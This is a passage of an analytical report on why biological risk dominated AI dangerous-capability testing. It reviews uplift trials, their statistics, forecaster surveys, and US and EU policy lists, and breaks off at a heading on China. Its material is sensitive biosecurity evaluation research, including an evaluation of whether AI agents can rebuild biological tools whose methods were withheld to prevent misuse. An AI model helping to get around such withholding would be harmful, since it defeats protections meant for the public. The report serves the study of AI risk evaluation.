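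Sociologists have described the community more neutrally. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They concluded that recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforced each other. A student might join a reading group, take a job through the community's career advice, and then write for the forums that had persuaded them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on this study to warn of a monoculture that relies heavily on trust and reputation. These descriptions fit what 1a3orn found in the citations, but they would also fit most young scientific fields. Ahmed and colleagues also studied AI safety as a whole, so their work is evidence that a loop could form in biology testing, but not that one did.

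Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's latest criticism suggests that the habit is older than the network. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argues that since the 1980s analysts have greeted each new technique, from DNA synthesis to gene editing, as the one that would let amateurs make weapons. They tend to study only the first stage of a project and to start from the worst case. The Soviet Union's own experience was quite different. A factory in Kazakhstan received full protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon that a Russian institute had designed, and still needed five years and a visit from the designers to produce it. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, Open Philanthropy inherited a bias that American biodefence already had. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, also told VentureBeat that officials had been tracking AI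 risks long before effective altruists arrived, and that anyone who thought they were being duped was wrong. (His company sells AI testing to the government.)

Scientists were still divided in September 2026. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, in an essay that Portside republished as *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), asked whether the latest warnings from AI companies were accurate, a way to talk up the companies' value before selling shares, or a distraction from less popular subjects. She guessed that the truth was somewhere in the middle. The Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review reported in *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) that quite a few scientists thought existing precautions were enough.

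### How to tell a loop from an early warning

A self-reinforcing agenda and a correct early warning should look different eventually, but at first they look much the same, because in both cases a small group raises an alarm before there is much evidence.

People whose agenda was self-reinforcing would tend to bury reassuring results, but the network and the developers have published several. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), OpenAI and RAND each reported that a language model gave people no statistically significant advantage over the internet. RAND did so after accepting biosecurity funding from Open Philanthropy. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper on SecureBio's own refusal test, acknowledges another null result, from laboratory work with mid-2025 models.

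Publishing a null result is not enough to show that the agenda isn't self-reinforcing, because people also have to be willing to change their minds. The BioTIER paper points out that so many participants failed in both groups that the laboratory study could easily have missed a real effect, and it calls for more laboratory research. That reading of the statistics is sound, but a critic would also have predicted the call for more research, since a positive result would have led to more tests too.

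Money from outside the network is another good sign, provided that the people spending it are free to disagree. The US Defense Department commissioned a report on AI and the life sciences from the National Academies, as the executive order required. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* describes the scope of that report, which was published in March 2025 and found that the AI tools of the time could not design an entirely new virus. Critics regard the order as a product of the loop, but it led to one of the more sober assessments of the danger.

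The most persuasive evidence would come from people who have no tie to the network and nothing to sell. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* only partly meets that standard, because some of its authors worked for Cohere and Mistral, which make AI models. It concluded in December 2024 that current models posed no immediate risk. *How to solve AI biosecurity* faults the paper because OpenAI was describing its models as close to its High threshold by April 2025. But the models had improved in between, so the paper could have been right about the old ones and OpenAI right about the new ones.

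Forecasts with dates are useful here because they can be shown to be wrong. Anthropic said in 2023 that the danger might become real in two to three years, and it tightened its safeguards in May 2025, close to the early end of that range. But Anthropic made the forecast, ran the tests and judged the outcome itself, which makes the success less impressive.

Secrecy makes this harder to check. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) said that the real-world effect of AI on weapons remained unclear, partly because key evidence about attackers, their technical difficulties and the safety tests was confidential. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* recommends mandatory public sharing of research materials, but publishing the materials from some biological tests would be reckless. It would be safer to give sceptics such as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley confidential access and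 let them publish their conclusions. A funder could also announce before a trial begins what result would lead it to spend less on the subject.

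## Did later controlled experiments bear out the early warnings?

Later controlled experiments only partly bore out the early warnings. Those warnings relied on studies that had no comparison group using only a search engine. Researchers began to correct this in early 2024 and have since published about ten trials that compare people who had an AI model with people who didn't. Models helped a great deal with written questions about biology and sometimes with planning, but the one large laboratory trial detected little benefit.

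### Small trials in 2024 and 2025

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises most of these trials and adds a new one. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In a trial published in early 2024, RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts rated how viable the plans were, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about 64 of 100 repeats. But the sample was tiny, and the models dated from summer 2023 and still had their ordinary safeguards, so they sometimes refused to help.

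OpenAI's study, from the same winter, had 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Access to the model raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift, because the differences were not statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. The more comparisons a study makes, the more likely it is that at least one will look significant by chance. Anthropic's trial of Claude 3 that year, with 30 experts in three groups, also found no significant uplift.

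The first positive result came from Anthropic in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Two contracting firms supplied the participants, and Deloitte graded the plans. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without a model, and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The institute found no such trial from six other developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

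Gupta and colleagues report only descriptive statistics for the trial with the 2.53 ratio, and its groups were so small that two or three good planners could account for much of the gap. Anthropic also ran a laboratory exercise with eight people in 2025 and saw no evidence of uplift. Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a similar pilot with ten of its own staff, none of whom had laboratory experience. The five with a model tended to do better, but that group is too small to support much of a conclusion.

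### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial that best fits the threat model. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Each person had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

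Active Site gave participants goals but no protocols for five tasks, three of which together stand in for the process of making a virus. Participants had to pick what they needed from a list that included irrelevant items. Active Site used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody practised making anything dangerous. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

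Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). AI had no detectable effect on this measure, which Active Site had chosen in advance as its main one.

The secondary results look a little better for the models. On the task of growing human cells, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80 and 63 percent, a significant difference. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group got further in 21 of them. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than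 the main result.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped.

### What a null result can exclude

"No significant difference" is easy to misread as "no difference". Suppose a trial has two groups of 75, and four people in each (5.3 percent) complete the task. The best estimate of uplift is then a factor of 1, but with so few successes, luck could easily have made either count two or eight. For either group alone, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 2 to 13 percent.

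Statisticians usually calculate the range for the ratio on a logarithmic scale. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is

√(1/4 − 1/75 + 1/4 − 1/75) ≈ 0.69

A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 1.35 on the log scale. Converting back from logarithms gives a range from 0.26 to 3.9, so the results are consistent with the model having cut the success rate to about a quarter or almost quadrupled it. Active Site used slightly different counts and a different method, and its interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

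The trial rules out an increase in the success rate from 5 percent to 50, which would have led about 38 people in the AI group to finish, rather than four. It is also strong evidence against the effect that Active Site had planned for, a rise from 19 to 40 percent. But it doesn't rule out a doubling. If the true success rate with AI were 10 percent, a group of 75 would still produce four or fewer successes about one time in eight. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

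A bigger trial would help, but it would need many participants. If the true success rate were 5 percent in both groups, researchers would need about 300 people per group to rule out a doubling, even if the two groups' results were exactly equal. To have an 80 percent chance of ruling it out, given random variation, they would need about 600 per group. Easier tasks would reduce the number needed, because more successes would give a more precise ratio, but researchers would learn less about whether people could make a weapon.

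The trial also differed from a real attack in ways that a larger sample would not fix. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. This made the task easier for novices, but 156 hours is much less time than a determined person could spend. The trial also measured novices' average performance, whereas the threat model is about a very rare person who may be unusually persistent or clever.

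The models also go out of date. Active Site published its results in February 2026, about eight months after the first session, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 while participants were still working in the lab. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, wrote for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that such trials often don't fit developers' release schedules.

### Why the models didn't help more

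A later analysis of the same data suggests that the null result occurred because the models gave bad advice. The result had seemed to support the scholars who argued that practical skill can't be learned from text.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations and notebooks. They looked at an early step of one core task, choosing the right materials and method. People could do this entirely at a computer, so a language model ought to have been good at it. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people with AI who ordered materials as having ordered correctly, but many had ordered several items, only some of which were right. By their last attempt, 27 people were using the wrong materials and four more the wrong method.

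That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41 percent) did. The original count gave a rate of 12 out of 56, or 21 percent, which made the lab work look about twice as hard. Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a new trial might find more uplift.

This analysis is good but has one obvious weakness. People who chose the right materials were probably more careful than the rest and would have done better in the lab anyway. The 41 percent is therefore an upper estimate of how the whole group would have done with good advice, as Rodriguez and colleagues partly acknowledge. SecureBio also has a view to defend. A week earlier, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) had argued in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory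 experience. But researchers can test the new analysis's prediction by repeating the trial with current models.

### Later trials on paper

Two large trials in 2026 tested novices on written work and got quite different results.

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, worked with SecureBio on *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). ("In silico" means on a computer.) Novices answered biology questions from eight sets, with or without AI. Their accuracy was about 5 percent without it and over 17 percent with it. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times greater accuracy is a ratio of odds; the ratio of the two percentages is closer to 3.5. On SecureBio's virology test, novices scored 5.1 percent without AI and 27.7 percent with it, above the 22.1 percent that individual virologists had averaged.

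This is the strongest evidence of uplift so far, though for a fairly narrow skill. The models already scored well on these tests on their own, so a novice could gain a lot by copying a good answer. Laboratory work requires more than that, which is probably why *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

Amazon's trial, which Gupta and colleagues ran with the consultancy Nemesys Insights, tested something closer to the original worry. In it, 527 non-experts, 139 of them in biology, wrote plans for attacks meant to harm at least 100 people. Some worked without a model, some used an unreleased model from the start, and some wrote a plan without it and revised the plan with it the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

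Amazon counted an improvement as "material" only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met that standard. Biology showed the least uplift of the four domains. A real but moderate improvement could fail this test, so the model may still have helped the biology group. But the result weakens any argument for biology's priority that is based on how much models help. Amazon added safeguards for radiological weapons and reported that the model then passed a second round of testing.

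The grading also shows why expert judgement should be treated with caution, because the experts disagreed widely. Technical experts gave the biology plans written with AI an average 2.6 percent chance of causing mass casualties, while experts on terrorist operations gave them 19.6 percent. Both groups were guessing, since nobody can check by carrying out the plans.

### Trials with experts

Trials with trained biologists are rarer, even though many biosecurity specialists worry more about experts than about novices. In OpenAI's trial, experts gained more from GPT-4 than students did, but neither gain was statistically significant. In 2026 Anthropic reported two trials in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, one on a virology protocol and one on planning a catastrophic scenario. The participants were biologists with doctorates but no expertise in weapons. On the virology task, those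 with the model scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet.

That is a substantial gain, but the protocols still didn't work. According to *Section 2*, part of an unofficial digest of the system card, people using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. *CB Threat Models*, from the same digest, reports that in the catastrophic scenario, graders judged no plan to be both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. The model tended to overcomplicate things and was poor at telling workable ideas from unworkable ones.

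Critical errors fell by about a third from one model to the next, from 6.6 to 4.3. A single critical error can stop a project, so the drop may not have made anyone more dangerous yet, but counting errors can show progress before anyone succeeds. For experts, this drop matters more than the null results of 2024. All of these trials were done on paper, so how much current models help trained biologists in the lab is still largely unknown.

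### Did the network's studies always find danger?

The table lists the main trials by who paid for them or, where the funder is unclear, who ran them.

| Trial | Funder or organiser | Participants | Task | Result for biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Run by RAND, which had biosecurity gifts from Open Philanthropy | 15 teams | Attack plans | No significant uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI | 50 experts, 50 students | Written tasks | Mild at most, not significant |
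| Anthropic, 2024 | Anthropic | 30 experts | Written tasks | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic | 8 to 10 per group | Acquisition plans | Scores 2.53 and 1.70 times as high |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic | 8 people | Laboratory work | No evidence of uplift |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | Run by a US national laboratory | 10 novices | Laboratory work | Slight trend, far too small to judge |
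| Active Site, 2026 | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio, Packard Foundation | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 | Run by a data company and an Open Philanthropy grantee | 57 novices | Question sets | About 5% without AI, over 17% with it |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic | Biologists with doctorates | Virology protocol | 0.64 with AI, 0.37 without |
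| Amazon, 2026 | Amazon | 139 novices in biology | Attack plans | No material uplift |

Three of the ten trials have a clear tie to the network. RAND's and Active Site's main results were null, while SecureBio's trial with Scale AI found large uplift. Results from developer-funded trials are just as mixed. Ten trials are too few for a serious statistical analysis of funding, but the type of task and the age of the model seem to predict the results better than the source of the money. Amazon's trial is the main exception, because it tested a recent model on written tasks and still found no material uplift in biology.

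Active Site's trial is the most useful one for judging the critics' claims. Sentinel Bio, which has ties to effective altruism, helped pay for it. Righetti, who had estimated that AI could add thousands of expected deaths a year, was a senior author, and a SecureBio researcher sat on the committee that judged who had attended enough sessions to count. Two of the funders had a representative on the advisory board. If the network paid for the answers it wanted, this trial was its best opportunity, but the researchers registered their main measure in advance, kept the assessors from knowing which participants had AI, and published a null result that contradicted their own expectations. Kathleen Vogel, one of the two scholars who had argued that analysts neglect practical skill, also sat on the advisory board.

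So the charge that the network runs only studies that could not have produced reassuring results was fair to the 2023 experiments but is wrong about the later ones. A weaker charge, that reassuring results don't change what the network does, is harder to dismiss. After the null result, SecureBio and RAND looked for reasons why the models had failed, but nobody has scrutinized the positive result on the question sets as hard.

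Still, researchers normally investigate surprising results, and this investigation found errors in how the original analysis had counted successes at one step. Critics would have a much stronger case if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, got another null result, and the same people explained that away too.

### What forecasters made of the evidence

Trials measure skill, but policymakers want to know about the risk of an epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with excellent forecasting records. The institute asked them to estimate the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how various AI abilities and safeguards would change their estimates.

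In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of such an epidemic at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI systems gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median expert thought that safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders would together bring it back to about 0.4 percent. On these figures, the two measures would remove almost all of the added risk, which is less alarming than the fivefold increase that people usually quote.

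Open Philanthropy had been funding the institute since 2022, but its grants don't show who paid for this survey. The more important question is whether anyone can make such forecasts well, and Active Site's trial offered a rare chance to test that.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's result before it was known. Most expected the models to help a good deal.

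| Group | Predicted success without AI | Predicted success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Forecasters with strong records | 8% | 16% |
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst even though they knew the most about the work, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The groups were small, but this result is a reason for caution about any estimate that relies mainly on subject experts, such as the median of 0.3 percent.

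Sixty-five of the 77 answered again after learning the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. This small change is reasonable, because one null result with mid-2025 models shouldn't change a forecast for 2028 very much. Their disagreement is more troubling. In the first round, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold difference. The definition of a human-caused outbreak also covered laboratory accidents, which chatbots may have little to do with.

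Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how they would judge the risk if a future trial found fivefold uplift in the laboratory, with 25 percent succeeding with AI and 5 percent without. The median risk rose to only 0.7 percent. In the 2025 survey, AI abilities that included a high score on a written test had raised the median to 1.5 percent. The panels and questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it is odd that weaker evidence raised forecasts more. The forecasters expected 7 percent of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026. SecureBio and RAND's analysis suggests that this may be too low.

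### From "it could help" to "we can't rule it out"

In 2023 Anthropic claimed that a model without safeguards could help an attacker more than the internet could. The first controlled trials did not confirm this. When Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their safeguards in 2025, both made much weaker claims. Anthropic wrote that it "could no longer confidently rule out" such help for people with a basic scientific education.

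This change partly follows from how the tests work. A written test can reassure developers when a model scores low, but it can't show that a high-scoring model is dangerous. Once models do well, developers have to find a harder test or act without knowing whether the model is dangerous. They have usually acted without knowing, because good trials take most of a year and developers release models every few months.

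Defenders see this as ordinary prudence, because filters on a narrow set of topics are a fairly small burden for a developer and a pandemic could kill millions. Proof of the danger might come only with an attack. Steph Batalis of Georgetown's CSET told Transformer that cybersecurity researchers can study a huge number of real attacks, while there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological ones. There may never be enough data to settle the matter in the usual way.

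Critics argue that no model can meet a standard that requires developers to rule out a doubling before they relax safeguards. Active Site's trial found no uplift on its main measure, but the interval runs up to 2.62, so a developer held to that standard would still have to keep its safeguards. A trial large enough to rule out a doubling would need about 1,200 people for eight weeks, and the models would be out of date before it ended. They conclude that the rules can only get stricter if positive results tighten them and null results can't relax them.

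Both sides have the arithmetic right. "We can't rule it out" easily justifies a filter that stops a chatbot from discussing a few dangerous procedures. It is a much weaker reason to ban open models, since a ban would deprive many people of something useful, and it is not evidence that a model is dangerous.

Developers have since made more confident claims. In December 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm, according to Transformer. In February 2026, Anthropic based its safeguards for Claude Opus 4.6 on abilities the model had demonstrated, not just on uncertainty about what it could do, but the company was still unsure how far test results carry over to the real world.

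### The latest findings

The newest results concern experts more than novices. In September 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the very specialised knowledge that a well-funded team would need to design and use a new biological or chemical weapon. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for that decision, notes that most of it comes from people who tried to get help from the model and found its strategic judgement and original ideas inadequate. This evidence is direct, but it depends on how skilled those people were at using the model. Two months later, Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2 relied on graders' estimates of time saved, without a comparison group.

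Reflection AI compared ten people who used its downloadable model, Beam, with ten who used another model. The median score was zero in both groups, so Beam was no obvious improvement on the other model. Because everyone had a model, the trial can't show how either one compares with the internet.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has turned to testing what AI models can do on their own. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (October 2026) reports on a test that AISI built with SecureBio. Some developers of biological design tools withhold part of their methods to prevent misuse. The test examined whether AI agents could rebuild such tools from limited published information. If they could, withholding methods would be much less useful. Governments and developers rely on such safeguards, and a trial with novices could not show whether agents can get around them.

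Evidence from real users has also begun to appear. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic made public in September, in which scientists used Claude for worrying biological research and Anthropic blocked them. The cases don't measure uplift, because there is no way to tell how far the scientists would have got without the model. But they involved scientists, whereas most trials so far have recruited novices.

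## Would biology have come first without this network?

The network's money and grantees clearly influenced how developers test for biological danger, but developers might have started with biology anyway. For decades, governments had ranked biological weapons among the worst weapons, a pandemic had just killed millions of people, and the chatbots of 2023 were far better at answering questions than at carrying out tasks.

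### Six explanations that need no network

Officials have long grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together. A United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction in 1948 to include all four, and governments have since built offices and laboratories around the category. FAS's *Bio x AI*, a set of policy proposals from the Federation of American Scientists, points to American national laboratories that often assess technologies with CBRN implications. Arms-control specialists still link these weapons, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* describes a meeting of more than 100 experts on how AI may affect both kinds of risk. An official asking in 2023 which AI dangers threatened national security therefore already had a list that included biological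 weapons along with the three other kinds.

Most private testing of AI models can't cover nuclear weapons because information about their design is secret. American law treats this information as secret even if a private citizen works it out, so a company can't simply hire physicists to write an answer key. Anthropic has relied on a government agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, to test its models for nuclear risks. The federal testing centre, CAISI, also has a limited public role in this area. The House Science Committee (2026) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of what CAISI's unclassified evaluations cover, but doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

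Chemical weapons are easier to test for, and there was an early and alarming demonstration of the risk. In 2022 researchers at a small American drug company reported that their AI system had proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours, including some known nerve agents. They had run the exercise for a conference held by a Swiss government laboratory. But nerve gas doesn't spread from person to person, so one chemical attack can't kill nearly as many people as a pandemic could.

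The best argument that biology would have come first anyway is that companies can't test for nuclear weapons and chemical weapons kill fewer people, which leaves biology at the top of the official list. This argument assumes that a small group could start a pandemic, a claim the network did more than anyone else to argue for. But the 1918 influenza had already shown how much harm a pandemic could do.

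Covid-19 made the potential scale of a pandemic hard to ignore, which probably explains why executives and senators listened in 2023. Specialists were already concerned before the pandemic, and Open Philanthropy had put biosecurity at the top of its list in 2015. Covid-19 also gave Republicans a separate reason to worry, since many of them believed that the virus had escaped from a Chinese laboratory. But someone drawing mainly on Covid-19 would worry about natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, while the tests were about a malicious beginner using a chatbot.

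Convenience also mattered, because a biology exam needs only text, which the models of 2023 could produce. A realistic hacking test needs a model that can operate a computer, and a persuasion test needs people to persuade. This helps explain the timing, but it doesn't distinguish biology from chemistry, where questions are just as easy to write. Biology also lost its advantage over cyber once models could use software, because a computer can score a hacking test without experts.

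The scientific training of the companies' founders is the weakest of these explanations. Dario Amodei of Anthropic trained as a biophysicist. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has a doctorate in neuroscience and shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures. People with that training may find biological danger easier to imagine. But OpenAI, whose chief executive left university before finishing a computer science degree, tightened its safeguards within two months of Anthropic doing so. Amodei also had close personal ties to Open Philanthropy's leadership, so the effect of his training can't be separated from the network's influence.

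Together, these explanations make it likely that biology would have been near the top of the list of AI risks even without this network. They explain much less well why the tests focused on novices, pandemics and failed virology experiments.

### Five domains compared

If the network's funding determined what developers tested, the domains with the most funding should also have the most tests. The entries below are rough judgements, and the money column covers only published grants.

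| Domain | Money from the network and similar donors | Existing experts | Ease of testing | What models have shown | Amount of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Large for biosecurity, smaller for AI tests | Many, but few at AI companies | Easy on paper, slow in a laboratory | Beat virologists on written tests; little measured help in the laboratory | Heavy |
| Chemistry and nuclear | Little for AI tests | Many, often in government | Chemistry easy on paper; secrecy restricts nuclear | Mixed; radiological plans improved in Amazon's trial | Moderate, with chemistry often joined to biology |
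| Cyber | Some | A large commercial industry | Easy to automate | Took over a hardened simulated network unaided | Heavy and rising |
| Autonomy, including self-improvement | Large | Few outside AI companies and safety groups | Coding tasks easy, long-term behaviour hard | OpenAI's High rating for self-improvement in 2026 | Heavy |
| Persuasion | Little | Many, in psychology and marketing | Possible in small experiments, hard in real politics | Changes opinions in experiments | Light |

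Funding alone does not easily explain why biology came before autonomy, the risk that humans lose control of AI. That risk is the central concern of the network's AI safety donors, and Coefficient Giving paid for early work on it at Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI first tightened their safeguards because of biological risk.

Persuasion fits the funding explanation better. These donors fund little work on it, and OpenAI dropped it from the categories tracked under its main safety policy in April 2025. But persuasion also lacks the natural threshold that hacking has. A model either breaks into a network or doesn't, while no clear line separates advertising, campaigning and manipulation.

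In each of the three heavily tested domains, tests are easy to score and a catastrophe is plausible. Chemistry tests are also easy to score, but the potential catastrophe is smaller. Nuclear weapons could cause a catastrophe, but companies can't easily test for that risk, and persuasion is weak on both criteria. This pattern suggests that developers test for dangers that they can measure and that could be catastrophic. It could have arisen without a network, but a network could also have contributed, because philanthropists can make a danger measurable by paying for the test.

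Five cases are too few to separate these explanations. The table lists four possible causes of the amount of testing. A simple statistical model would give each cause a weight and add a constant, and those five adjustable numbers could fit the five cases perfectly even if the model were wrong. The causes also affect each other. Grants fund the training of experts, who write tests, and the tests reveal abilities that attract more grants. Donors may also choose a domain for the same reasons developers do, in which case money and testing would rise together even if neither caused the other.

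### How cyber rose without much philanthropy

Cybersecurity is the most useful comparison because it already had a testing industry. For decades, companies had paid people to break into their systems, and hacking competitions had produced many puzzles with known solutions. An AI developer that wanted a cyber test could hire from this industry or adapt one of the puzzles.

Coefficient Giving helped pay for Cybench, but cyber depended much less on this money than biology did. Without the grant, banks, software companies and intelligence agencies would still have wanted to know whether models could hack.

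Cyber then overtook biology in OpenAI's ratings in 2026 because models became much better at it. Their takeover of Britain's hardest simulated network confirmed this improvement, which people could take seriously without a theory about rare catastrophes.

Biology could probably have become a priority without this network, but more slowly. Software flaws and attacks turn up in ordinary business, so people notice when models get better at hacking. Skill at virology is much less visible, and SecureBio's test revealed it more than a year late. Without an organisation that wanted to build such a test, developers might have taken longer to discover that skill, and cyber might have come first.

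Without this network, biology would have taken longer to become a priority, though how much longer is a guess. A delay of a year or two seems more likely than permanent neglect, because developers could have bought biology tests from federal contractors such as Gryphon Scientific. But the field moves so fast that two years would have been enough for cyber risk to become the top priority instead.

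### What the Trump administration kept

The Trump administration disliked effective altruism and revoked President Biden's AI order, so its policy is a good test of whether biology's priority depended on sympathetic officials. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which the White House published in July, lists cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons as possible risks of the most powerful models, and puts CAISI in charge of evaluating models for them. Biosecurity and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure each get their own section, but chemical and nuclear weapons do not.

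The administration kept biology while deliberately dropping other priorities of the previous government. In the same plan, annotated in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), it told the federal standards agency to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. The addition of "explosives" also suggests that the list was drawn from terms the security services use, since the network has shown little interest in bombs.

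The biosecurity section is less original. It has three proposals:

- The government should properly enforce its rule that federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen.
- Suppliers should share data so that they can spot suspicious customers.
- CAISI and the security agencies should build and maintain AI evaluations, a proposal that appears word for word in the plan's section on national security risks as well.

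The purchasing rule grew out of measures that predate concern about chatbots. *Public Comment*, Carter and Teran's submission for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), traces it to voluntary commitments by DNA companies and to federal guidance from 2010. The Sloan Foundation claims some credit for that guidance, so philanthropy may have played a part, but the funder was a different one. Biden's order turned the commitments and guidance into a rule. Trump renewed it in May 2025 in an order mainly about dangerous pathogen research, a subject that had become important to Republicans through the argument over Covid-19's origin.

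Grantees of the network also lobbied for the result and adapted their case to the new government. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) titled the introduction to its submission "Biosecurity is a Good Investment for National Security and the Market". The center got much of what it wanted, but not a requirement that CAISI put biosecurity first, which it described as one of its principal requests. The plan assigns CAISI biosecurity, cyber and the other weapons without ranking them. The center later argued that CAISI should put pandemics first when carrying out the plan.

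The administration seems to have had its own reasons for caring about biology and to have taken most of the details from what was already available. This falls far short of an independent assessment of whether chatbots help people make weapons, and the plan cites none.

### How the list reached Brussels

The European Union's choice is easier to trace. Its *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary guide for developers of general-purpose AI, names four risks that signatories must always assess: CBRN attacks or accidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The drafters chose these four "taking into account international approaches", a phrase that refers to the EU's AI Act.

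The European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the Act's introductory text, contains the longer list that "international approaches have so far identified". Its wording closely follows a code of conduct that the G7 governments agreed in October 2023. That code expanded a list from voluntary commitments that seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made at the White House three months earlier. All three texts list lower "barriers to entry" for weapons development as a risk. The companies' version began with "bio, chemical, and radiological risks" and left out nuclear weapons.

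The EU openly acknowledged that it had inherited its list, which came from talks between the White House and companies that had already begun testing for biological risk. It is unclear how much the network contributed to those talks, but European lawmakers could adopt the wording without knowing who had first suggested it.

The drafters did make an important choice about the other risks in the recital's list, which include bias, discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy. The code covers disinformation partly under manipulation, and it treats discrimination and privacy as examples for developers to draw on when they look for further risks. The chairs who led this work describe themselves in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* as independent experts appointed by the Commission. Some of the code's criteria favour sudden catastrophes by giving weight to harm that moves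 fast, is hard to reverse and needs only a few people to cause it. A pandemic attack meets all three of these criteria, while discrimination in hiring meets none of them well.

The code doesn't put biology ahead of the other three risks. But it will help keep biological testing going, because signatories normally have to bring in independent evaluators with expertise in each risk. Few organisations can provide such evaluators for biology, and SecureBio is one of them.

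### China's different order

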